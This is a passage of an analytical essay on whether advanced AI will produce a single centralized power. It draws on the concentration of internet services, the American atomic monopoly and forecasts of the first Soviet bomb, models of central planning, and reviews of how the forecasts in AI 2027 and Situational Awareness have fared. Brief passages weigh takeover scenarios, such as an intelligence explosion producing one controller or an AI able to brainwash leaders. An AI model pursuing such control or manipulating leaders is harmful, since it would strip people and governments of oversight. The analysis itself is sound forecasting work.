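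Later figures are higher, though they don't measure quite the same thing. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) cites Labovitz's finding that about 90 percent of consumer traffic in 2019 came from a handful of giant content companies and content delivery networks. A content delivery network keeps copies of other people's websites on servers near their readers. In *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025), AppLogic Networks, which sells traffic analysis, attributes more than half of 2024 traffic to eight companies: Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Netflix, Disney and TikTok. Alphabet's YouTube accounts for more than 10 percent.

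Website hosting varies much more from place to place. Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, examined the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries in May 2023. Their centralization score is almost identical to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so it converts easily:

| Country | Sites served by the largest provider | Approximate index |
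| --- | --- | --- |
| Thailand (most concentrated) | 60% | 3,550 |
| United States (median) | 29% | 1,360 |
| Iran (least concentrated) | 14% | 410 |

Cloudflare, an American content delivery and security company, is the largest provider in every country except Japan, where Amazon is the largest. Every site counts equally in these figures, whatever its traffic, and the provider recorded is often the company that delivers a page instead of the one that stores it. The final version of the study is *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025). When Habib presented it in 2026, with additional measurements from May 2025, she still described hosting as "not uniformly centralized".

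The certificates that prove a website's identity are more concentrated, because browsers trust only a limited number of issuers. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that American issuers supplied 75.9 percent of certificates for European Union domains and 77.8 percent for domains of the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia. The largest issuer, Let's Encrypt, is a nonprofit that earns little money from its large share because its certificates are free.

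Search is the most concentrated service that people use directly. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90 percent of US searches in 2020, and almost 95 percent of those on mobile devices. Its browser, Chrome, accounted for roughly 70 percent of web use worldwide in 2025.

Apple and Google run the two main app stores. AppLogic found that on a typical day 91 percent of households with fixed connections contacted Google's store and 66 percent contacted Apple's. So at least 57 percent contacted both, presumably because people in one home own different phones. But each phone usually depends on one store. Until European law forced a change in 2024, iPhone owners had no practical alternative to Apple's.

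### Why services concentrated

Network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join, explain much of the concentration in social media and messaging. Suppose a newcomer has 60 friends on one messaging service and 40 on another. If the services exchange messages, as email providers do, she can reach all 100 from either. If they don't, she will probably join the one with 60, making it larger still. Dyson's argument that customers can easily switch works for news sites, but a person who switches social networks on her own loses her connections to the friends who stay.

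Scale also gives a company more data. A search company learns from users' clicks which results were useful, and it learns faster with more searches, especially about rare questions. Advertisers want large audiences and evidence that their ads worked. According to AppLogic, software that measures advertising collects data from 93 percent of fixed-line households every day. Advertising also lets the leading services be free, so a new competitor can't attract users with a lower price.

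The difficulty of security leads smaller operators to rely on large ones. Anyone can still run an email server, but Nottingham explains that fighting spam has made this much harder, so most people leave it to specialists. If a large provider decides that mail from a small server is spam, the server's operator can do little about it.

Websites have a similar problem with attacks that flood them with traffic. Suppose 1,000 sites each suffer such an attack on one day in 1,000, at random. If each site defends itself, they need enough total capacity to absorb 1,000 attacks. A shared provider that can absorb five at once will cope on more than 99.9 percent of days. The provider can also use the same servers to deliver pages quickly around the world, which no small site could afford to do alone. But its mistakes affect every site that uses it. When Cloudflare failed for several hours in November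 2025, ChatGPT, X and many unrelated sites went down too.

Default settings matter because most people keep them. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion, mostly to Apple and other companies that controlled browsers and phones, to be the default search engine. In September 2025 the judge in the search case banned exclusive contracts of this kind but let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for placement.

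Still, being the default isn't enough for a product to win if people clearly like it less. The Microsoft Network came with Windows 95 but lost to the open internet, as Steinberg had bet it would. Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, was close enough in quality to Netscape that coming with Windows helped it win. In May 1998 the Justice Department sued Microsoft for using its monopoly in operating systems to gain another in browsers, and *Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave Microsoft memo* recounts that the settlement brought concessions but no breakup. Chrome later overtook Internet Explorer, even though Windows users had to download it.

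### Why open standards did not prevent it

Nottingham defines centralization as a situation in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function of the internet. He distinguishes this from technical centralization, where the failure of one machine or cable stops a service, and from political centralization, where a country controls how a function is supplied across the whole internet. Engineers can fix technical centralization by adding spare machines and cables, but this doesn't change who owns the service. Google's search engine, for example, runs in many data centers, and Google controls all of them.

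Iran shows that web hosting can be dispersed while the state keeps control over internet access. It has the least concentrated hosting of the 150 countries, partly because local companies host about 65 percent of its popular sites. Yet its government can cut off the connection, and all the hosts available to an Iranian website owner are within the state's reach.

Open standards can't prevent concentration because companies don't have to use them, and because a company can follow them and still dominate the services built on them. The Web's protocol lets anyone open an online shop, but it can't prevent shoppers from all choosing Amazon. The chat protocol XMPP was designed so that users of different services could talk to one another, as they can by email. Many of the largest services that adopted it didn't allow this, so their users could message only people on the same service.

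Technical fixes often move control elsewhere. A blockchain spreads record-keeping over many computers, but a few people may own most of the currency or write most of the software. Nottingham therefore calls decentralized standards necessary but not sufficient. He puts more hope in making it easy to switch providers and in laws that require services to work together. Standards bodies can support these efforts by having good specifications ready.

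### Tim Wu's cycle

The legal scholar Tim Wu argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that information industries move in a cycle. Amateurs and small firms open up a new medium, and then one company or a cartel closes it, often with the government's help. Eventually a new invention or an antitrust case breaks it open again.

The telephone fits this pattern well. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies sprang up, and by 1907 they had about half of America's telephones. AT&T then bought or connected most of them and dominated the business until the government broke up the company in 1984. American radio went from amateurs to national networks in about a decade. Cable television inspired hopes much like those of the 1990s. *Blue Skies, Strange Bedfellows* describes a 1970 article in The Nation that predicted cable would bring a communications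 revolution and called for the government to commit to an "electronic highway". Cable companies became local monopolies in most American towns.

Computing fits this pattern less closely. IBM's dominance gave way with the rise of personal computers, Microsoft came to dominate personal computers, and the Web then opened a way around Microsoft. By 2015, as Petri's *20 Years Later* observed, Microsoft's rivals made the most popular browsers and ran the most popular app stores. But Windows still led on desktop computers, so the Web had not ended Microsoft's older monopoly.

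The internet is a harder test of Wu's theory. Search and social networking closed much as the theory predicts, but the underlying protocols have stayed open through more than thirty years of commercial use, so the internet could count as confirmation or refutation, depending on the layer. The cycle also has no fixed length, so it is of little use for forecasting. It does give equally good reason to doubt that early openness will last and that the first company to close a medium will keep it forever.

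Control of a medium also doesn't necessarily extend to everything people do with it. In 1866 The Nation wrote that the telegraph might put the world's commerce into the hands of "a few great houses" and turn small dealers into salaried clerks. Western Union gained a near monopoly of American telegraphy that year, but small dealers survived.

### What a forecaster could have said in 1995

A good forecast in 1995 would have treated each layer separately:

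| Layer | Evidence in 1995 | Reasonable forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocols | Published rules that many networks already used | Probably stay open, with some risk that Microsoft takes them over | Still open |
| Wires into homes | A second wire costs almost as much as the first | Few suppliers in any one town, many worldwide | Largely correct |
| Hosting and delivery | Cheap servers, but savings from scale | Very uncertain | Ranges from dispersed to highly concentrated by country |
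| Browsers | Copies cost nothing, and Microsoft controlled the desktop | One leader at a time | Netscape, then Internet Explorer, then Chrome |
| Search, social networks and marketplaces | Network effects in the telephone business | One or a few leaders in each | Google, Facebook and Amazon lead in many countries |
| Publishing | Almost free | Open to nearly everyone | Billions of people post, mostly on a few sites |

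Forecasting this concentration was harder than it looks in hindsight. Few people in 1995 knew that search would be an important business, and the first large content delivery network was three years away. The outcomes in the rows on wires and social networks would have been the easiest to predict, because the telephone had already shown how both kinds of concentration work.

One of the least ambitious forecasts did best. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Netscape, said in 1995 that "no single company will control everything", and none does. If each of five layers were certain to be dominated by one of the same four firms, with equal chances and independent contests, the probability of one firm winning all five would be 4 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.4 percent. But if the winner of the first layer had a 70 percent chance of winning each of the next four, the probability would be 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. The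 chance that one firm controls everything depends much more on whether power in one layer carries over to others than on how concentrated each layer is.

Dominance in one market has only partly carried over to others. Microsoft extended its dominance from operating systems to browsers but failed in search and phones. Google has search, the leading browser, the most widely used phone software and YouTube, but it lost to Meta in social networking and to Amazon in shopping and cloud computing. None of these companies controls the territory where its users live. China has more than a billion internet users, and its government blocks both Google and Facebook.

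## Whether past cases are a fair comparison for AI

Computing, electricity and the internet each became centralized at some layers and dispersed at others. Anyone who uses past technologies to forecast AI has to choose which ones to compare it with and which outcome to count. Those two choices can move the estimate from about 10 percent to almost 80 percent.

### How the choice of cases decides the answer

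One simple way to turn past cases into a probability is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If an outcome happened in s of n past cases:

probability that it happens next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a short record from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose a critic of single-controller forecasts compares AI with electricity, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. No single organization ended up controlling any of them, so the rule gives AI a 1 in 6 chance of becoming centralized. An opponent replies that the critic left out technologies that did become concentrated, and adds the telegraph, the telephone and advanced computer chips. Three of the seven cases now count as centralized, so the rule gives 4 in 9. The estimate rises from 17 percent to 44 percent without any new evidence about AI.

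The opponent's cases need careful coding too:

| Candidate | What became concentrated | How to code it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Union | Most American telegraph lines, from 1866 | Concentrated, in one country |
| Bell telephone system | Most American telephone service, until 1984 | Concentrated, in one country and under regulation |
| Advanced chipmaking | The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine tenths of the most advanced processors | Concentrated worldwide, at one layer |
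| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips | The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced kind | Concentrated worldwide, but part of the chipmaking case |

TSMC makes its best chips with ASML's machines, so treating them as two independent cases is double counting. Counting them separately would give four concentrated cases out of eight, and an estimate of 1 in 2.

A bigger problem is that the two lists use different criteria. The critic asked whether anyone controlled a whole technology, and the opponent asked whether one company dominated a market. If we apply the opponent's criterion to all seven technologies, the personal computer counts as concentrated because of Microsoft, the internet because of Google's search engine, and the mobile phone because most of the world's phones have run Google's software for over a decade. Only electricity doesn't count,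 since its monopolies were local. Six of the seven therefore count as concentrated, and the rule gives 7 in 9, or 78 percent.

If we ask instead whether any company gained control over the world's governments, the answer is no in all seven cases, and the rule gives a probability of 1 in 9, or about 11 percent. That figure comes mostly from the formula, which gives 50 percent with no cases and can't go below 11 percent with only seven, so it isn't evidence that one technology in nine produces a world ruler.

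Past industries give good reason to expect market concentration in at least one layer of AI, but almost no evidence about whether a single centralized power will emerge. ASML has no competitor for its best machines, yet it could not ship one to a Chinese customer after the Dutch government let its export license lapse in 2019.

### The atomic monopoly

Companies operate under governments, so their history is weak evidence about what happens when a government gets far ahead. The closest case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, from July 1945 to August 1949. During those four years, several prominent writers thought the bomb would require a single world authority.

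Three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing an article about the atomic bomb. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, called for an international authority with the sole power to make the bombs, control of all uranium and enough troops to protect both. He thought this authority would be "irresistible" and would end war, but he called the idea utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it. He preferred an American-led order to the destruction of civilization, and thought the United States could impose one in the next few years with "one or two wars" at most. He doubted that it would, because it respected international justice.

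Scholars still disagree about what Russell later advocated. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war against the Soviet Union. David Blitz replies in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent one.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American government's own plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. If it had succeeded, the authority might have been able to block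 any military challenge without setting taxes or moving borders.

James Burnham, an American political writer, had no faith in such plans. In 1940 he had expected a few superstates, probably three, to divide the world, but the atomic bomb changed his mind. In *The Struggle for the World* (Burnham, 1947), he argued that if two countries had atomic weapons, each would have to strike first because it couldn't trust the other not to. He dismissed the idea that fear of retaliation would prevent war. He therefore thought that safety required a monopoly on atomic weapons, that only the United States or the Soviet Union could hold one, and that holding it meant dominating the world. He concluded that a "World Empire" had become possible and that someone would try to establish it.

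George Orwell made the rival prediction in October 1945. *You and the Atom Bomb* proposed that weapons which are expensive or hard to make favor despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. Muskets had helped the American and French revolutions, but only three or four countries could afford atomic bombs. Orwell expected two or three superstates to possess the bomb, tacitly agree not to use it against each other, and rule everyone else in a permanent "cold war".

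Orwell's forecast was much more accurate than Burnham's. Two superpowers did emerge, and they never used the bomb against each other. But Orwell also expected power to become more concentrated than it did. He thought the superstates might be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity and that subject peoples would lose all power to revolt. Instead, dozens of colonies became independent, the Soviet Union broke up, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia.

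### How long people expected the monopoly to last

Most American officials thought the Soviet Union would need much longer to build a bomb than it did. The table combines estimates from War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*:

| Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
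| --- | --- |
| President Truman | Never |
| General Groves, who ran the American bomb project | About 20 years after the war |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mid to late 1950s |
| An engineer writing in *Look* magazine, 1948 | 1954 |
| CIA, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 |
| Many scientists | 1952 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| What happened | August 29, 1949 |

The Air Force was the one institution that got the date right, according to Marginal Revolution.

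The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as its analysts learned more. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave the same date, and gave mid-1950 as the earliest that was even "remotely possible". CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test in August 1949. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they repeated it again about three weeks after the test, in a paper they finished three days before Truman announced it.

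Most of the error came from assumptions about the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Analysts concluded that the Soviet program had to be slow, and this belief led them to dismiss evidence against it. In early 1947 they learned that a factory in eastern Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have the ore for such a large program, but the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts didn't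 know about.

The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. But the Soviets had stolen American secrets, recruited German scientists and read what the United States published after the war. They also knew that a bomb would work, which Steury calls an "incalculable advantage".

Experts clearly overpredicted how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet bomb implied a monopoly of about eight years, but it lasted four. However, several of these forecasts relied on the same belief about uranium, so they are closer to one mistake than to seven independent ones.

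Forecasters could make the same mistake with AI. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, much as it once restricted uranium and processing equipment. A rival might make up for worse chips by using more of them, as the Soviets did with low-grade ore. Forecasters therefore shouldn't estimate a rival's delay from the controls alone, though the controls may still be useful, since good chips may be harder to replace than good ore.

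### Why the United States did not use its lead to rule

The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States limited military power. The country had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe.

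American leaders also had moral and political reasons not to attack. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war spread after 1945 and influenced military planning, but it went against a strong American ideal of never striking first, so its supporters were often cryptic about it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that killing millions in an attack that nobody could call self-defense would have been politically unacceptable. The commenter concludes that whether a lead is decisive depends partly on the values of whoever has it.

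Both explanations probably matter, and they are hard to separate. If the bombs couldn't have won the war, the United States gave up little by holding back. The belief that the monopoly would last until 1953 may also have made a decision seem less urgent than it was.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs supports the critics' argument because it was complete and still didn't produce a single centralized power. But it differs from a large lead in AI in at least one important way, because atomic bombs could destroy a city but couldn't police it, collect its taxes or run its factories. An American world empire would have needed millions of soldiers and officials, and advanced AI might be able to do their work.

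Nuclear deterrence is another difference that favors the critics. In 1945 no country could retaliate with atomic weapons, but today a leading AI power would face rivals who can. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon therefore doubts that even enormous economic growth from AI would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

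Fearon's argument is strongest against conquest. It doesn't rule out a takeover from inside a government, and Fearon concedes that an AI able to brainwash leaders would create problems that air-gapped command systems can't solve.

### Where AI resembles earlier technologies

The 1960s computer forecasts failed largely because computing became cheap. AI is getting cheaper even faster. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Ware reported a 300-fold fall for computing over ten years.

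Whether cheap copies of AI disperse power depends on whether people need a good model or the best one. A company in 1980 wanted a computer that could do its payroll, and once a small machine could do that, larger machines hardly mattered. The same may be true of AI that answers customers' questions or checks a tax return. But an army or a research laboratory in a race wants to be ahead of its opponents, so a cheap copy of last year's AI may not help it much.

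AI is also easier to copy than most earlier technologies. Each new power station needs its own turbine, and stealing the design of an atomic bomb doesn't provide any plutonium. A trained model is a file, which anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. Software is similarly easy to copy, and its history is mixed. Easy copying gave billions of people access to computer programs, but it also let Microsoft supply an enormous market from a single product.

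Microsoft's example shows the effect of a large fixed cost. Writing an operating system costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so the largest seller has the lowest cost per user. Training an AI model is also a fixed cost. Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year beyond what it costs to run the models, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training to stay competitive. The market can then support six equal developers. If the $60 billion doubles every year while the necessary training budget triples, after three years developers have $480 billion to cover budgets of $270 billion each, which is enough for only one developer. If both grow at the same rate, the market can keep supporting six.

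This makes AI training more like electricity generation than like the personal computer, at least while budgets are growing quickly. But a developer can get around the limit if a government covers its losses, as governments do with airlines, or if its models support another business, such as selling advertising.

Most leading developers also depend on the same few suppliers. They train on chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines, so a better machine tends to help several of them at once. Electric utilities similarly bought turbines from the same few manufacturers, and none of them could get far ahead by having a turbine the others couldn't buy. A developer could still gain an advantage if a supplier sold only to it, either by choice or because a government forced the supplier to.

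No earlier technology could improve itself the way AI might. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but people supplied most of the ideas. If AI takes over that work, the historical cases will lack the mechanism on which people base their predictions of a single controller.

A calculation shows how much this limits the use of history. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, that one would lead to a single controller half the time, and that otherwise the chance is 2 percent. The total is:

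0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6 percent

If this person lowered the 2 percent to 1 percent because of the history of earlier technologies, the total would fall only to 10.8 percent. Nearly all of that total comes from the chance of an explosion and what would follow, and we can learn very little about those from the personal computer. We can learn somewhat more from the atomic monopoly, because it shows what one government did with a sudden lead.

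### The comparison with mainframes

Ahn makes the most direct case that AI will follow the same path as the personal computer. New phones and laptops contain processors designed for AI, small models are becoming more capable, and a technique called retrieval lets a model look things up in a user's files. Ahn compares this to the period when personal computers began to supplement mainframes. People would gain privacy, faster responses and AI that works offline. Hospitals and public agencies could adapt AI to records they aren't allowed to send elsewhere.

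These are good reasons to expect more AI on personal devices, but weaker reasons to expect them to displace data centers, because two of the conditions that helped the personal computer have changed. One is the cost of sending data. In the 1970s, sending data over a telephone line could cost more than the computing itself. Sending a question to an AI model now costs almost nothing, because it is only a few kilobytes of text.

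Data centers also have an advantage in running AI that mainframes didn't have in running payroll. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read most of the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A data center can read them once for many customers at the same time. If it serves 50 people with each reading, its chip produces up to 50 times as much text as the same chip would for one person at home. The home chip also sits idle most of the day.

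Falling costs could still make this advantage unimportant, just as a mainframe's efficiency stopped mattering once it saved only a few cents. But many people want AI to do long and difficult tasks, and they may keep choosing larger models for these tasks even as prices fall. AI will most likely end up like the rest of computing, with a lot of processing on personal devices and even more in data centers.

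The personal computer also brought in new manufacturers and programmers who didn't need IBM's permission. In Ahn's version of personal AI, a central developer still trains the model. Users of an open-weight model can keep it even if the developer later withdraws it, but users of a closed model that runs on their phones may lose it with the next update. The comparison with the personal computer therefore works much better for open-weight models.

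### Whether central decision makers still lack local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbors like, for example, but much of that knowledge is hard to write down or goes out of date before it reaches the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that sufficiently powerful AI weakens Hayek's case, because it can turn local knowledge into data that others can use and can process far more data than any human manager.

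Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Everyone decides how much effort to invest, and people invest more if they own the café and would keep its value after a quarrel. If a manager's knowledge can't be transferred, it is always better for the manager to own the café. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is better for two cafés when:

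λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the payoff from extra effort, and α is the share of that payoff a manager could get without headquarters. If a manager could get 20 percent of the payoff without headquarters, central ownership wins once coordination raises the payoff by more than 60 percent. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also win below that level.

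With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is still 20 percent and headquarters can keep track of ten. Coordination would then have to multiply the payoff by about 12. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination only has to multiply the payoff by just over 1.2. This is Leavitt and Whisler's 1958 argument in mathematical form, with AI in place of the computers they expected to help senior executives.

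Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to transfer, such as how to market a product or manage suppliers. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and control inventory as well as a chain does, and wouldn't need to join one. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at developing new products as teams without it. He also notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, he adds, give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely.

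Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but think central control will still prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is partly about which industries matter, since an electric grid needs constant coordination and two restaurants in different towns need almost none.

Their evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software to set when each store mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This fits the theory, but nearly all of it happened before modern AI, and chains also grew because of cheap imports and bulk buying. Even now, if the four leaders were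 equal in size, they would add only about 400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000.

The model is also little help in predicting how many headquarters there will be, because it assumes there is only one. Ten rival café chains could each move every decision from local managers to headquarters and still compete fiercely. For a single controller to replace them, one central planner would have to do better than all the competing companies together, and Hayek was originally attacking the claim that a planner could do this.

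AI would help a central planner with calculation, but people would still have reasons to hide what they know. A factory manager who expects the planner to set a target will understate what the factory can produce, as Soviet managers did. AI could detect some of this with sensors and records. But Fearon cites an economic theorem that no procedure, however clever its designer, can guarantee honest answers in every kind of collective decision. Surveillance and threats would also reduce the problem, but they have drawbacks that most theories of efficient ownership leave out.

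### The record of long-range technology forecasts

Studies of old forecasts should reveal any general tendency to predict too much centralization, but most have measured something else, such as whether predicted technologies arrived on time. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright examined the list in 2002, his judges thought fewer than half had arrived on time, though the share was about 80 percent in computing and communications. The list included home computers, so at least some forecasters in the 1960s anticipated them.

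In a 2013 comparison of forecasting methods, Shannon Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on quantitative methods were more accurate than those based on judgment, and that accuracy fell as the time horizon grew. Forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too early as too late. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Luke Muehlhauser found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score or had no probabilities attached, which makes it hard to say how good people are at long-range forecasting.

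None of these studies classified forecasts by whether they predicted concentrated or dispersed power, so they can neither confirm nor rule out the bias that critics allege. Among well-known examples, Drucker's forecast of a computer utility and the CIA's estimate of the Soviet bomb erred toward centralization, while Gilder's forecast of an internet without a center erred toward dispersal, so anyone could make forecasts look biased in either direction by choosing which ones to quote.

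A proper test would collect forecasts from a period without looking at how they turned out. Judges who didn't know the forecasters' names would then compare the predicted concentration with the actual concentration at the same layer and date. If 60 percent of the errors were toward centralization and 40 percent toward dispersal, the test would need about 190 independent errors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Forecasts are seldom independent, so the number needed would be much higher.

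## How forecasts of AI concentration have turned out so far

Forecasts of a single controller can't be graded yet, but we can check some of the same forecasters' predictions about how far ahead the leading company in the AI race would be by now and whether anyone else could keep up.

### The lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* put OpenBrain's American competitors 3 to 9 months behind it in late 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own scenario, estimates that the real lead among the top American companies was smaller, at 0 to 2 months.

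For most of the scenario's numbers, the team calculated a pace of progress. If a quantity took twelve months to reach a level the scenario predicted in six, its pace is 0.5. Overall, progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average gives 75 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent instead of the predicted 85. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, someone apparently from the team wrote that revenue had pulled further ahead of the forecast and that valuation was now about on trend.

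The team graded the leading company's lead less rigorously than anything else in the review, although that grade matters most for concentration. They gave a range of 0 to 2 months in one sentence, without a calculation or the name of the company in front. A reader complained about this and doubted that any company was ahead overall, since each was best at different things.

The forecast overestimated the leader's advantage by slightly more than the lead in months suggests, because real progress was slower than in the scenario. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a two-month lead equals about 1.3 months of progress in the scenario, which is less than half of the smallest lead in the forecast.

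Newer scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, allow a rough check. In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

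The best scores rose about two points a month between April, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159, and September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 169. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress. The lead was probably more than measurement error, since Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only three points lower. But they published the comparison two days after Anthropic's release, when its lead was likely at its widest.

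First place has changed hands often. In Epoch AI's scores from the previous winter, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 153 in November, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 154 in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 157 in February and GPT-5.4 Pro had 158 in March. Those differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

Google's results this year show how much a company's distance from the leaders can change. In early September, its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157, about what the best models had scored in February and March. By that measure, Google was about six months behind, in the middle of the range that *AI 2027* predicted for OpenBrain's rivals. Gemini 4 Argon closed most of the gap within six weeks. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, so the company may never have been as far behind as its public releases suggested.

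A critic made the same objection to Kokotajlo's scenario, arguing that discoveries leak too easily for a lead to last. Kokotajlo agreed that the race was closer than he had realized, but attributed this to OpenAI faltering. He expected regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual values to be followed by more ordinary ones, to restore a lead of a couple of months for one company within a few years.

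Anthropic's lead in November 2026 fits that reply well, but a couple of months is less than the scenario's minimum of three. Regression to the mean also applies to unusually long leads. If the typical lead is two months, a company nine months ahead should expect to lose most of its lead, unless something new, such as AI that does the research, changes what is typical.

### Open models and secrets in *Situational Awareness*

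In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to stop publishing their best ideas, which would make their approaches diverge and make it much harder for open source to compete. He also thought secrets could protect an American lead over China if the companies guarded them far better than they did at the time.

Two reviewers have graded the essay, both with heavy help from AI. For the first review, in March 2026, the human reviewer supplied the prompts and framing, Anthropic's Claude did the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini criticized that analysis over two rounds. For the second, a scorecard from mid-2026, Claude did much of the research and drafting. The second reviewer was also responding to the first review, so their verdicts aren't independent.

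The scorecard rates three of eight predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong. The prediction rated wrong was that open source would fade and proprietary algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. The reviewer's evidence was that Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones, cost much less and included real innovations. The March reviewer had instead picked the essay's forecast of AI revenue as its clearest miss.

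Several readers disputed the grade. The most capable models did stay proprietary, and one commenter argued that people would not invest so much in the leading companies if those companies had no lasting advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that the leaders could keep an advantage even if open source kept up reasonably well, but replied that secrecy gives only a temporary lead if anyone can download a similar model months later. He would reopen the question if the gap grew past about 18 months for two consecutive model generations.

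The word "fade" also overstates Aschenbrenner's claim. He said that competing would get harder, which is at least arguable because the strongest open models now come from a few well-funded companies. His claim about secrets is harder to assess because it was conditional. The companies never adopted the security he wanted, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. It would probably have prevented only some of the catching up. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which requires only access to a model's answers, and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, credits its progress to its own architectural inventions.

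### How far behind open models are

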